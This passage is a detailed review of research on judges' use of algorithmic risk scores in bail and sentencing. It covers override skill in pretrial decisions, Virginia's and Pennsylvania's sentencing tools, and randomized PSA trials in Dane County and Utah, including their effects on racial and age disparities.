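3. They plot the judges on a graph, draw a straight line through the points, and extend it to a judge who releases the whole group. Such a judge would leave no outcomes missing, so the line gives the misconduct rate for everyone in the group.

Suppose judges who release 80% of the group see misconduct in 14% of those they release, and judges who release 90% see it in 13.5%. Extending the line to full release gives 13%, or 104 of the 800 defendants. Repeating this at nine score cutoffs gives the algorithm's misconduct rate for release rates from about 70% to 100%. The lottery's rate, 14.7%, comes from applying the same method to all defendants.

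Unlike Kleinberg and colleagues' comparison of judges in New York, this method also covers people whom most judges jailed, but its accuracy depends on how accurate the line is.

### Most judges did worse, and a few did better

On average, the misconduct rate among people judges released was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm at the same release rates. This is a substantial difference, since the average misconduct rate was about 16%. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, with a standard error of six percentage points.

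Angelova and colleagues also estimate that 69% of judges did worse than the lottery. The lottery ignores the scores, so even a judge who followed the tool in most cases and tossed a coin in the rest should beat it.

The 90% figure is an estimate, not a direct count of judges. In the raw data, 76% of the judges had a higher misconduct rate than the algorithm. Many judges heard too few cases for their rates to be reliable, so Angelova and colleagues estimated how much of the variation between judges' rates was due to chance. Correcting for it raised the share to 90%, and a different correction gave 92%.

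Luck alone doesn't explain the differences between judges. Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. If the earlier cases predicted that a judge would perform one point worse than the algorithm, the judge's performance in the later cases was about 0.7 points worse on average.

### What the better judges did differently

To compare good and bad overriders, Angelova and colleagues put 43 judges in a "low-skill" group because each had at least a 90% probability of doing worse than the algorithm. They put the other 19 in a "high-skill" group. This second group probably includes some judges who didn't beat the algorithm, since it makes up much more than the 10% of judges who did. Overall, though, the high-skill group's misconduct rate was 1.5 percentage points below the algorithm's, while the low-skill group's was 3.5 points above it.

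The high-skill judges overrode the tool about as often as the other judges did, and at similar scores, so they were not simply deferring to it more. Both groups also treated the facts that the tool uses in much the same way. For instance, both were about 13 to 15 percentage points less likely to release a defendant who was already on probation or parole than one with the same score who was not.

They differed more in how they used the other details in the report. The table shows, in percentage points, how much each detail changed a defendant's chance of release compared with similar defendants who had the same score.

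| Detail in the report | High-skill judges | Low-skill judges | Does it predict misconduct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-state address | −3.3 | −9.1 | Not much |
| No phone number | −6.4 | −9.6 | Not much |
| Violent charge against an adult | −4.4 | −2.0 | Yes |
| Any aggravating factor | −0.5 | +2.3 | Yes |

The low-skill judges put more weight on the details that mattered less. (The difference for phone numbers could be chance, and Angelova and colleagues don't publish the figures behind the last column.)

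Low-skill judges also seem to have reacted more to earlier cases involving other defendants. After they heard the case of someone arrested for a homicide or another serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. High-skill judges' rate barely changed, though the difference between the groups is only borderline significant. Across all judges, the rate fell by ten points for non-white defendants and less than one point for white defendants. The drop faded by the fourth shift, and misconduct among the people released did not measurably decrease, so the judges do not seem to have learned anything useful from the earlier case.

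In a survey that 28 of the judges completed, the low-skill judges put more weight on race when deciding whether to set money bail. High-skill judges put more on mental health, substance abuse and what the defendant could afford. These answers roughly match what the judges did in court. Low-skill judges set money bail about ten percentage points more often, and high-skill judges made more use of supervision, drug or alcohol treatment and orders to stay away from victims.

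A judge's experience, party, race, gender and whether they had a law degree did not predict skill. Judges who had been police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group, but I wouldn't make much of this, since it was the only clear result among several traits tested on 62 judges.

These details explain very little of the high-skill judges' advantage. Angelova and colleagues trained a model to predict the decisions of high-skill and low-skill judges from the facts the tool uses. If the judges had always done what the model predicted, both groups would have had similar misconduct rates, slightly above the algorithm's. The high-skill judges' actual rate was 1.7 points lower than their predicted decisions would have produced, and the low-skill judges' was 2.8 points higher. Adding the other details from the report to the model hardly changed either number. This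 is puzzling if judges decide mainly from the report, though they may be combining its details in ways the model missed.

Some of the judges' apparent skill may also come from the conditions they attach to release. The method assumes that these conditions don't affect whether a defendant commits misconduct. But supervision or drug treatment might prevent some missed court dates and arrests, in which case judges who ordered them more often would look better at predicting risk than they really are. Angelova and colleagues cite research finding that money bail doesn't change defendants' behaviour, but that finding doesn't show whether treatment or supervision does.

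### How far to trust the line

The lottery result implies, strangely, that the defendants judges jailed would have committed misconduct less often than those they released. Judges released about 828 of every 1,000 defendants, and about 132 of those committed misconduct. According to the line, releasing all 1,000 would have led to 147 cases. The 172 people in jail would therefore have added only 15, a misconduct rate of about 9%, compared with 16% among those released.

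I find it hard to believe that judges were this bad at choosing whom to jail, though it's possible. The jailed defendants had about 16 prior arrests on average, twice as many as the released defendants. The estimate of 147 also has a wide margin of error. At the upper end of its 95% confidence interval, about 167, the jailed defendants would have had a misconduct rate of about 20%, higher than that of the released defendants.

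The share of judges who did worse than the lottery also depends heavily on the method. It falls from 69% to 41% without the adjustment for shifts, and rises to 92% if a curve replaces the straight line. For felony cases alone, it is 14%. I would therefore not rely on the claim that most judges were no better than random.

The comparison with the algorithm is much more robust, because it depends less on the people whom judges rarely released. Under the same two changes of method, 97% or 98% of judges did worse than the algorithm. In another check, Angelova and colleagues extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge at each cutoff and assumed that everyone beyond that point would have committed misconduct. Even then, 87% of judges did worse.

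### Were the judges aiming at something else?

The comparison assumes that judges were trying to minimise misconduct at their chosen release rate. Angelova and colleagues defend this assumption on legal grounds. In this city, the law lets bail judges consider a fact about the defendant only if it bears on the risk of misconduct, and judges are told so explicitly. A judge who releases a riskier defendant out of sympathy for their family is therefore pursuing a goal the law doesn't allow, so the study doesn't need to account for it.

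But judges may want something other than what the law permits. The measure of misconduct also counts a missed hearing and a shooting equally, so a judge who tolerated missed hearings in order to prevent violence could look unskilled while doing the job well.

Angelova and colleagues answered this by repeating the analysis with other measures. When they counted only arrests for violent crimes, 94% of judges did worse than the algorithm. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its estimated cost to society, 91% did worse. They also looked separately at groups defined by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge, in case judges were deliberately lenient towards some of them. In each group, at least 74% of judges did worse. The more accurate judges tended to have smaller racial gaps in release, so the low-skill judges were not giving up accuracy for racial equality.

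I think this answers the objection about violence, but it works less well for motives that cut across these groups, such as sparing a defendant who looks after a sick parent. If judges acted on such motives, as Angelova and colleagues accept, the study would still show that they fell short of their legal task, but not that they misjudged the risk.

Some evidence suggests that other motives matter. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed. This is close to the election test missing in Kentucky, and it fits Albright's idea that judges worry about blame. The finding would also fit judges becoming harsher before an election,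 whether or not they had a recommendation to point to.

Rearrest is an imperfect measure because it depends on where police look. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi argue for relying more on outcomes such as missed court dates, which depend less on police resources. On missed court dates alone, 76% of judges still did worse than the algorithm, but only 20% did worse than the lottery.

### Forbidding overrides, or allowing some of them

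Taken at face value, the results suggest that forbidding overrides would have kept slightly fewer defendants in jail and reduced misconduct by about a tenth. Of every 1,000 defendants, the judges released 828, of whom 132 committed misconduct. If the judges had followed every recommendation, they would have released about 845, of whom about 117 would have committed misconduct.

Following the algorithm in every case would also have meant jailing the 3,142 people whom judges released against a detention recommendation, most of whom did not go on to miss court or get arrested. Nobody would have been able to correct an obvious mistake. Manchanda and colleagues give this as a reason to keep the power to override, for cases where the data are wrong or something unusual makes the tool unreliable. They add that people may regard a human decision as more legitimate.

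On these estimates, letting only the high-skill judges, who heard about a fifth of the cases, override the algorithm would reduce misconduct only slightly more than forbidding all overrides. Forbidding all overrides would cut the misconduct rate by 2.4 points, and forbidding them only for the low-skill judges would cut it by about 2.7. The extra 0.3 is probably an overestimate, because Angelova and colleagues sorted the judges using the same results that they then compared.

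A court would also struggle to identify the judges who override well. Override rates and years of experience don't distinguish them from other judges, most estimates of an individual judge's performance are too noisy to rely on, and a new judge has no record. Defendants might reasonably object if their chance of an exception depended on which judge was on shift.

*What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a court could instead make it harder to jail someone whom the tool recommends releasing, while leaving judges free to show leniency. The study compared judges who often followed release recommendations with judges who rarely did. The first group released more than three times as many defendants, yet the recidivism rate among defendants assigned to the two groups did not differ. Angelova and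 colleagues don't score harsh and lenient overrides separately, so their study doesn't show whether the harsh ones cause most of the harm.

The study suggests training judges instead. Courts could tell judges to ignore race, to check what a defendant can afford before setting bail, and to review the cases of people they released who later got into trouble. Judges would keep their discretion, but the study did not test whether training would help the weaker ones use it better.

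## Virginia and Pennsylvania: risk scores at sentencing

Judges weigh blame as well as risk at sentencing, so a judge who fully believes a risk score may still pass a sentence that doesn't match it. Virginia introduced risk scores at sentencing statewide in 2001. Pennsylvania introduced them in 2020, but its judges see only a recommendation based on the score.

### Virginia's two scores

In 1994 Virginia abolished parole, made people serve at least 85% of their sentences and lengthened sentences for violent crimes. These changes would fill prison beds. According to *Risk Assessment*, an overview of the scheme, the legislature asked the new Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission to study whether a risk score could pick out 25% of nonviolent offenders for alternatives to jail or prison.

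*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, a 2019 working paper by Stevenson and Doleac, describes the risk score developed by Virginia's sentencing commission. The commission studied 1,500 nonviolent offenders and built a points table to predict whether an offender would be convicted of a new felony within three years of returning to the community. The table adds up points for age, gender, employment, marital status, the current offence and criminal record. After a pilot in six court circuits, the commission introduced the score statewide on July 1, 2002. It covers people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offences who have no violent convictions and whom the state's sentencing guidelines would send to jail or prison.

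The commission set the cutoff so that the 25% of defendants with the lowest risk fell below it, and raised it by three points in July 2004. For anyone below the cutoff, the judge's cover sheet has a ticked box recommending "alternative punishment". Alternative punishment means probation or a shorter jail term if the guidelines call for more than 12 months, and probation or another sentence without jail if they call for 12 months or less.

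The score for sex offences came a year earlier, in July 2001, and works in the opposite direction. It raises the top of the guidelines range by 50%, 100% or 300%, depending on which of three cutoffs the offender reaches. If the range originally went up to ten years, a judge could give up to 15, 20 or 40 years and still comply with the guidelines.

Judges can ignore both scores. The guidelines are voluntary, though a judge who goes outside the range has to give a written reason. A ticked box only widens the range, so a judge who disregards it and imposes the usual jail term doesn't have to explain why. Virginia's legislature appoints the state's judges and decides every eight years whether to reappoint them, whereas Kentucky's judges face voters.

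Most felony convictions come from guilty pleas, and prosecutors often have the defendant's risk score while they negotiate. Some of the apparent response by judges therefore reflects how prosecutors responded to the score.

### Sentences moved, but the jails didn't empty

In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that judges changed their sentencing in response to the nonviolent score, but with no detectable gain in public safety or drop in the incarceration rate. The study's *Online Appendix* (2023) gives detailed estimates. Stevenson and Doleac used the commission's felony sentencing records and matched them to court records to find each defendant's race and gender.

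They first compared people on either side of the cutoff, using 9,404 defendants who received a score in the first two years of scoring. Those just above the cutoff got sentences about 23% longer than those just below it. The estimate is almost the same in the working paper and the published version, but the published one has a wider margin of error. According to the working paper, people just above the cutoff were also six percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison.

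The score's influence went beyond the cutoff. Once judges had it, sentence length rose about a quarter more steeply with predicted risk. But judges followed recommendations for diversion only 44% of the time. Even that figure overstates the tool's influence, since judges also diverted 16% of the people without a recommendation and would presumably have diverted many of the low scorers anyway.

To estimate the overall effect, Stevenson and Doleac compared the two years before July 2002 with the two years after. They subtracted the change among defendants who weren't eligible for the score from the change among those who were. The table gives the published estimates, with 95% ranges calculated from their standard errors.

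| Outcome for eligible defendants | Change | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of jail or prison | +1.0 point | −0.7 to +2.7 |
| Sentence length | +4% | 0% to +9% |
| New felony conviction within three years of sentencing | +0.8 points | −0.3 to +1.9 |
| New felony conviction within three years of release | +1.6 points | +0.4 to +2.7 |

The estimate in the first row rules out a fall in incarceration of even one percentage point, although the policy was meant to divert a quarter of nonviolent offenders. The likely reason is that judges became more lenient with people recommended for diversion but also treated the lack of a recommendation as a reason to be harsher, which the state had not asked them to do.

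In the working paper, new convictions within three years of sentencing rose by about one percentage point, a statistically significant increase. The published estimate is slightly smaller and could be due to chance. The evidence for a rise in convictions after release is stronger, but new felony charges over the same period show no clear change, so these results are not enough to conclude that the score increased crime.

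The lack of a decrease in reconvictions is also weak evidence. According to the working paper, sentences rose by about 10% for the riskiest fifth of defendants and fell by about 7% for the least risky fifth. With an average sentence of about 11 months, that is roughly one month more for the first group and three weeks less for the second. Suppose 20% of the riskiest group and 10% of the least risky would be convicted again within three years, with their crimes spread evenly over that time. The changes in sentence length would then reduce the overall reconviction rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point, and the study couldn't have detected a change much smaller than one point.

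The score was also a weak predictor, with an AUC of 0.579, not far above the 0.5 expected from chance. Stevenson and Doleac built their own model with many more inputs, including race, and reached only 0.591, so a better algorithm would probably not have helped much. They think prediction was hard because everyone eligible had committed a similar, fairly minor crime, which left few easy comparisons.

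In the working paper, people just above the cutoff were more likely to be locked up than those just below it, and eight percentage points less likely to face a new felony charge within three years. The difference was still six points after seven years. These results count against another explanation the paper tests, that jail makes people more likely to offend later and so cancels out the benefit of locking up those at highest risk.

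### The racial gap

White defendants were 11 percentage points more likely to score as low risk than Black defendants with the same guidelines sentence. The score doesn't use race as an input. Prior incarceration, employment, gender and marital status contributed most to the gap.

In the published estimates, judges also gave Black defendants sentences about 13% longer than those of other defendants with the same score and guidelines sentence, after accounting for differences between judges and several personal characteristics. But sentencing in Virginia was already unequal, and Stevenson and Doleac found no clear evidence that the score changed the racial gap statewide. Their estimate for sentence length is imprecise, ranging from a 5% fall for Black defendants relative to other defendants to a 14% rise.

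The working paper also found that, among the half of judges who responded most strongly to the cutoff, Black defendants' sentences rose by about 17% relative to white defendants'. This figure warrants some caution because these judges may also differ from the others in other ways. A later abstract, reposted by the AI Incident Database, omits the result and concludes that the tool neither increased nor reduced racial differences.

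### Young defendants

Virginia's table gives age a lot of weight. Being under 30 adds 13 points, while having served five or more earlier terms in jail or prison adds nine. Defendants aged 23 or over were 15 percentage points more likely to score as low risk than younger defendants with the same guidelines sentence.

Judges often treat youth as a reason for leniency. Slobogin and Stevenson (2018), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth*, point out that young defendants may be more likely to commit crimes but also less to blame for them. They worry that a judge who relies on a score may never weigh one against the other. The ticked box in Virginia doesn't show how much of a defendant's score comes from age, so a judge could easily count youth against someone without noticing.

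On the whole, Virginia's judges continued to favour young defendants. Those under 23 got sentences about 23% shorter than those of older defendants with the same score and guidelines sentence. This estimate hardly changes when Stevenson and Doleac also account for the risk predicted by their own model, so judges don't seem to have been picking out young people who were safer than their scores suggested.

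The leniency alone doesn't show that judges disagreed with the score, because a judge who never looked at it would also have been lenient. After the score was introduced, young defendants became four or five percentage points more likely to be incarcerated, relative to older defendants, and their sentences became 10–16% longer. So the score did make judges harsher towards the young, but much less than if they had followed it fully.

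Stevenson and Doleac simulated strict compliance in several ways, varying the sentence they assigned to each group. Young defendants' chance of incarceration would have risen by 8 to 16 percentage points, and their sentence length by 23% to 74%, relative to older defendants. The working paper reported increases of 15 points for incarceration and, in different places, 45% or 53% for sentence length.

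These are relative increases, and they don't necessarily mean more young people in jail. In one simulation of strict compliance, everyone below the cutoff avoids jail and everyone above it keeps their actual sentence. Incarceration falls by 19 percentage points overall. Since about 27% of eligible defendants were under 23, that works out to a fall of roughly 23 points for older defendants and 10 for younger ones, so most of the people spared jail would have been older.

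Stevenson and Doleac argue that judges were pursuing a different goal rather than misjudging risk, and that earlier studies may have mistaken such choices for errors. This is the omitted payoff problem, which Ludwig and Mullainathan expected to be worst at sentencing. The argument is plausible because the law has long treated young people as less culpable, but the data are also consistent with some judges underestimating how often young people reoffend. The argument is weaker for bail, where Angelova and colleagues found that most judges did worse than the algorithm even within age groups.

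### The sex-offence score and political cover

Stevenson and Doleac published their findings on the other score separately, in *The Counterintuitive Consequences of Sex Offender Risk Assessments at Sentencing* (2023). After the score was introduced, sentences for sexual assault rose, as the state had intended. But sentences for rape fell, by about 24% according to the working paper, even though the score could only raise the maximum.

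The guidelines are part of the explanation. For rape, the score could raise only the top of the range. For sexual assault, it could also raise the bottom, so a judge who wanted to be lenient might have to go below the range and explain why in writing.

That explains why the two groups differed, but not why rape sentences fell. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score gave judges a second opinion to point to if the person reoffended. Several judges offered this theory in interviews, which is somewhat better evidence than the anecdotes behind Albright's similar argument about Kentucky. Stevenson and Doleac doubt that judges had learned from the score that these defendants were less dangerous, because it ranks defendants without giving a probability of reoffending. But a judge who sees three unticked boxes might still infer that the person is fairly safe, so either explanation could account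 for the fall in sentences.

### Use of the score faded

The gap in sentences at the nonviolent cutoff was largest in the score's first two years. It shrank almost immediately, and in most later periods Stevenson and Doleac couldn't distinguish it from zero. The share of low-risk defendants whom judges diverted also fell, from 45–50% in the early years to 35–40% by 2017, and compliance declined in Kentucky as well.

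Training and novelty may have drawn attention to the score at first, or judges may have tried it and found it unhelpful. In a statewide survey cited in the working paper, only half of Virginia's judges said they always or almost always considered the score. One judge remarked, "I also don't go to psychics." Officials also completed a score for only about 70% of the defendants who appeared eligible, and the commission told Stevenson and Doleac that scores were more often missing when a plea deal had already fixed the sentence.

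Virginia later revised the table and removed employment and marital status, two of the inputs that had widened the racial gap in scores. The working paper found no change in sentences, racial disparities or recidivism afterwards. One would expect this if judges were paying little attention to the score by then.

### Pennsylvania: the score that judges didn't see

Pennsylvania's legislature ordered a sentencing risk tool in 2010, and courts began using it in July 2020. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 15 criminal court judges in five counties, along with probation officers and current and former staff of the state's sentencing commission. Only two of the judges regularly consulted the tool, and neither could remember a case in which it had changed what they did.

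The tool adds up points for age, gender, criminal record and current offence to give a score from 0 to 18 for the risk of another conviction within three years of release. Judges never see this number. They see a small box on the sentencing form, which reads "Additional Information" if the score is low or high and "NA" if it is in the middle. "Additional Information" is a recommendation to order a presentence investigation report on the defendant's background, which might lead to an alternative sentence. So the tool could affect a sentence only if the judge noticed the box, ordered a report they wouldn't otherwise have ordered, and changed their mind after reading it.

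Pruss traces the lack of use to three features of the organisations around the judges:

1. **County habits.** Some judges ordered a report after every trial, some only in serious cases and some almost never, and none wanted to change. In several counties, including the two largest, the reports contained little that a judge couldn't learn by talking to the defendant.
2. **Compromises in the design.** The commission received more than 100 public statements about the tool between 2017 and 2019, overwhelmingly against it. It responded by removing the most controversial parts, including the display of the score itself. This left judges with very little to use, and over half of those interviewed wanted different information.
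3. **Poor communication.** The pandemic disrupted the commission's training campaign. Several judges asked Pruss to show them where the recommendation was on the form. One phoned a supervising judge during the interview, not believing that the county had such a tool.

Many judges also disliked risk scores in principle. About half worried that a formula would ignore the defendant's humanity, and one said they were "elected to be a judge, not a robot". But Pruss found that these objections usually came up later in the interviews, as secondary reasons. A slight majority supported risk assessment at some stage of the criminal process, yet only one of its four strongest advocates regularly consulted this tool. Algorithm aversion therefore describes what happened poorly, since most of the judges had not formed a view of the tool's predictions and then discounted them.

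The sample of fifteen judges is small, and only 17% of those Pruss approached agreed to talk. Pruss also discloses having campaigned against this kind of technology. But the judges who agreed were probably more interested in risk tools than average, and some of those who declined said they didn't know enough about the tool. The commission's figures show no change in how often judges ordered reports. The finding that the tool had little effect is therefore fairly secure, but the relative importance of the three causes depends on how Pruss interpreted the interviews.

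A jump in sentences at a cutoff shows that somebody in the process was responding to the score or its recommendation. An override rate is weaker evidence, because it counts judges who disagree with a score together with judges who never look at it. In Virginia, sentences jumped at the cutoff in the early years. The judges who responded most strongly to the score were still about as lenient towards young defendants as other judges, which suggests that they saw the score and chose to limit its effect. After the jump faded, the sentencing records could no longer show whether judges had stopped looking at the score or had looked and decided against following it.

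Clearer forms and better training might have helped the Pennsylvania judges who didn't know the tool existed, but would have done less for those who understood it and had a reason not to use it. A presentence report can take 60 days or more, and low-risk defendants often face short sentences, so waiting for one could keep a person in jail longer than the sentence itself. One judge told Pruss they would not make someone wait another eight weeks in jail because of a computer program.

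## Wisconsin and Utah: randomized trials of the Public Safety Assessment

Researchers studying Kentucky and Virginia had to infer from past records what judges would have done without the new policy. In Dane County, Wisconsin, and in four Utah counties, a group based mainly at Harvard randomly chose the cases in which judges received the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). In both places, when judges saw the PSA, their decisions matched its recommendation about six percentage points more often. In Dane County, providing the PSA did not measurably change missed court dates, new arrests or time in jail.

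### From nine facts to a recommendation

Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic foundation, funded the PSA's development, which ended in 2013. According to *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020), the interim report on the Dane County trial, the designers wanted a tool that worked anywhere in the United States and didn't require an interview with the defendant. Kentucky's older checklist had required one.

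Court staff can find all nine of the PSA's inputs in official records. One is the defendant's age, and the others mostly concern past convictions and missed court dates. Race and gender are not inputs. The PSA turns these facts into two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of a missed court date and one for the risk of a new arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for a raised risk of arrest for a violent crime.

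The scoring is the same everywhere, but the scores don't come with a recommendation. Each jurisdiction writes its own decision-making framework, which combines the scores with local law, resources and attitudes to risk. (Below, "the PSA's recommendation" means the one that the local framework produces.)

The judge gets a printout or computer file with the scores, the nine inputs, the events behind them and the recommendation. Both trials tested this whole package, so neither can separate the effect of the prediction from the effect of the recommendation, which Albright tried to do for Kentucky.

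### How the Dane County trial worked

Dane County, which includes Wisconsin's capital, Madison, adopted the PSA in 2017, partly out of concern about racial disparities. A court official called a commissioner holds the first hearing after an arrest and chooses between cash bail and a signature bond, the local name for release on recognizance. As in Kentucky, defendants can't use a bail bondsman.

Staff calculated the PSA for every case but gave the commissioner the printout only if the case number ended in an even digit. A clerk assigned the numbers in order, and nobody else knew which number was coming next, so prosecutors couldn't steer a case into either group. The county was making other changes around this time, such as sending more text-message reminders of court dates, but these applied to both groups.

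The prosecutor and the defence lawyer, like the commissioner, could see the PSA in the even-numbered cases. Some of its effect may therefore have come from the lawyers' arguments rather than from the commissioner's own reading of it.

The trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, with two years of follow-up for each case. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) reports that only one judge took part in the study published from the first year of data. The first-year results may therefore largely reflect one person's habits. The final report refers to "commissioners" but doesn't give a number.

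### Small changes in bail, and none in what followed

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial's first 12 months. Judges imposed cash bail about as often with the PSA as without it. They gave defendants a signature bond instead in 705 of 943 cases without the PSA and in 705 of 948 cases with it.

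These totals don't show two changes that went in opposite directions. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compares the same decisions with the PSA's recommendations. The table gives percentages calculated from the paper's counts.

| Dane County, first year | Without the PSA | With the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Got a signature bond when the PSA recommended one | 85% (510 of 599) | 89% (543 of 613) |
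| Got cash bail when the PSA recommended it | 43% (149 of 344) | 52% (173 of 335) |
| All decisions that matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |

The printout made the commissioner slightly more lenient with one set of defendants and harsher with another. Agreement rose by a net 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of two points.

The PSA may also have affected men and women differently, although gender isn't an input. Women got signature bonds in 79% of cases without the PSA and 84% with it, while the figures for men were 74% and 72%. Imai and colleagues call the evidence suggestive. The sample included only 400 women, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

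In January 2024, Griffin, Danser and colleagues summarized the final results in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. Across the whole trial, decisions were modestly closer to the recommendations when the PSA was available. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new arrest, for example, 45% got a signature bond with the PSA and 58% without it. Bail of $500 or less accounted for most of the difference, rising from 19% without the PSA to 30% with it.

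But 28% of defendants in the PSA group were arrested for a new crime, compared with 27% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. The groups also did not differ significantly in missed court dates, violent arrests, days in jail before trial or measures of racial fairness.

The PSA may have made decisions more consistent. In the interim data, the type and amount of bail varied less when the PSA was available, a change Greiner and colleagues describe as strong. Reducing inconsistency was one of the original arguments for risk scores, though greater consistency doesn't necessarily make decisions better.

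### Why the outcomes may not have changed

Griffin and colleagues offer two explanations, both as best guesses. One is that the PSA didn't predict well in Dane County. Among defendants who spent at least a day out of jail before their cases ended, those scored as high-risk for missing court missed it only slightly more often than those scored as low-risk. But the riskiest high scorers may have stayed in jail, which would make the scores look less accurate than they were.

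The other explanation is that bail itself made little difference. Griffin and colleagues estimate that only about 5% of defendants would miss court or commit a crime on a signature bond but not if they had to pay bail. The rest would behave the same way under either decision. The estimate relies on statistical modelling.

If the 5% figure is roughly right, even a much better score could hardly have changed the results. Suppose the PSA changes the bail decision in ten of every 100 cases, and the decision affects the outcome for one defendant in 20. Even if every changed decision were an improvement, the PSA could change the outcome in only one case in 200, an effect too small for a trial with several thousand cases to detect. The summary's conclusion that the PSA "simply had no effect" is therefore too strong, although any effect on crime or missed court dates was probably small.

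### The commissioner alone, with the PSA, and the PSA alone

Ben-Michael and colleagues used the first-year data to estimate whether the PSA made the commissioner's decisions more accurate. They counted two kinds of mistake. Unnecessary bail is cash bail for someone who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. A missed risk is a signature bond for someone who then gets into trouble.

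The records show missed risks but not unnecessary bail, because of the selective labels problem. Randomization allows researchers to estimate the change in unnecessary bail anyway:

1. The two groups are alike on average, so about the same share of each would stay out of trouble if everyone got a signature bond.
2. Each of these harmless defendants gets either a signature bond, in which case the records show that they stayed out of trouble, or unnecessary bail.
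3. If the PSA group has more harmless defendants on signature bonds, it must therefore have fewer with unnecessary bail, by the same amount.

In the counts that Imai and colleagues published, without the PSA, 52.4% of defendants got a signature bond and had no new arrest. With the PSA, 53.1% did, so unnecessary bail fell by about 0.7 percentage points. Missed risks, meaning defendants who got a signature bond and were arrested again, fell from 22.4% to 21.3%. Together, the two kinds of mistake fell by about 1.7 points.

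This difference could easily be due to chance. A simple calculation from the same counts gives a 95% range from nine percentage points fewer mistakes to about five and a half more. Ben-Michael and colleagues used slightly updated data and adjusted for defendants' characteristics, and they also found no significant improvement. The first-year data neither show that the PSA helped nor rule out a useful benefit.

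It is harder to compare the commissioner's decisions with a system in which the PSA's recommendation is final, since no defendant in the trial faced one. If the commissioner gave a signature bond, the records show what happened next, whatever the PSA had recommended. If the commissioner and the PSA both chose cash bail, both were right or both were wrong. But in 7–9% of cases, the commissioner set cash bail and the PSA recommended a signature bond, and the records don't show what would have happened under that bond. Ben-Michael and colleagues consider the best and worst possible outcomes for these defendants, which gives a range for the difference in mistakes rather than a single number.

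Following the PSA alone would have led to substantially more unnecessary cash bail, with no clear difference in missed risks. The PSA recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while the commissioner set it in 25%.

Which system is better overall depends on how bad each mistake is. In the version of the study published in September 2025, Ben-Michael and colleagues find that the commissioner alone does better if unnecessary bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a missed risk. Below that ratio, the results are inconclusive. They did not find the PSA alone to be better at any ratio they tried, from 0.01 to 100.

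Angelova and colleagues found that about 90% of judges did worse than an algorithm, which seems to conflict with this result. But they compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, while Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the PSA with Dane County's harsher cutoffs. A more lenient framework could have recommended much less unnecessary bail from the same scores. The Dane County result is therefore better evidence against the county's framework than against the PSA's ability to rank defendants. The commissioner may also have been better than most judges.

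Counting mistakes this way also favours leniency, because only about three in ten people on signature bonds were arrested again. Few courts would consider it good judgment to give everyone a signature bond. But if the two mistakes are equally bad, that policy would have produced fewer mistakes than the commissioner did, unless more than half of those who got cash bail would have been arrested on signature bonds.

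Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked for the cases in which the commissioner should see the PSA. The best rule they found was to provide it only when the violence flag was on and both scores were fairly high, but this would have reduced mistakes by just one percentage point. They also tried replacing the PSA with Llama 3, a language model, which led to even more unnecessary bail than the commissioner's decisions did. Llama 3 is far behind current models, so this result is weak evidence of how they would perform.

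### Utah: the same tool, harsher judges

In Utah, a judge makes the first bail decision from a file, without a hearing, so neither the defendant nor any lawyer can speak. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) covers 9,855 first arrests in Davis, Utah, Weber and Morgan counties. In these cases, the file contained the charges and a sworn statement, usually from the arresting officer, that described the arrest in a paragraph or two. Judges could also search online for the defendant's criminal history.

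The trial randomized defendants rather than cases, so someone arrested again stayed in the same group. It excluded people whose out-of-state records Utah's software couldn't read.

Researchers knew what the PSA recommended in every case, even when the judge didn't see it. The table compares judges' decisions in cases where it recommended release on recognizance.

| Utah | Without the PSA | With the PSA |
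|---|---|---|
| PSA recommended release, as a share of all cases | 66.0% | 64.1% |
| PSA recommended release and the judge granted it, as a share of all cases | 13.3% | 18.0% |
| Share of release recommendations that the judge's decision matched | 20% | 28% |

The last row is the second row divided by the first. Release became about 40% more likely for these defendants, but judges still required cash bail from 72% of them. When the PSA didn't recommend release, judges granted it in about 15% of cases if they hadn't seen the PSA and 16% if they had.

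Across all cases in Utah, agreement with the PSA rose from about 42% to 48%. The increase was similar in Dane County, where agreement started at 70%. One might have expected a larger effect in Utah, because judges there had little else to read.

The PSA's bail recommendations were harsher than the commissioner's decisions in Dane County but much more lenient than the judges' decisions in Utah, so Utah's judges became more lenient overall, while the commissioner did not. A risk tool's effect on the use of bail therefore depends on how its local framework compares with what judges were already doing.

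Imai and colleagues also give rearrest rates over two years for each combination of decision and recommendation. Weighting these by the number of cases gives an overall rate of about 16.3% without the PSA and 17.1% with it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The extra releases therefore did not lead to a large increase in crime, though a small one is possible.

The PSA partly separated higher-risk from lower-risk defendants. Among defendants whose judges didn't see it, police rearrested about 13% of those it recommended releasing and 22% of the others.

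### Does a high risk mean that bail would help?

A risk score estimates what will happen if the judge releases someone without bail, but not how bail would change the outcome. Imai and colleagues divide defendants into four types to show why this distinction matters.

| Type | Arrested again if released without bail? | Arrested again if the judge sets bail? |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | No | No |
| Preventable | Yes | No |
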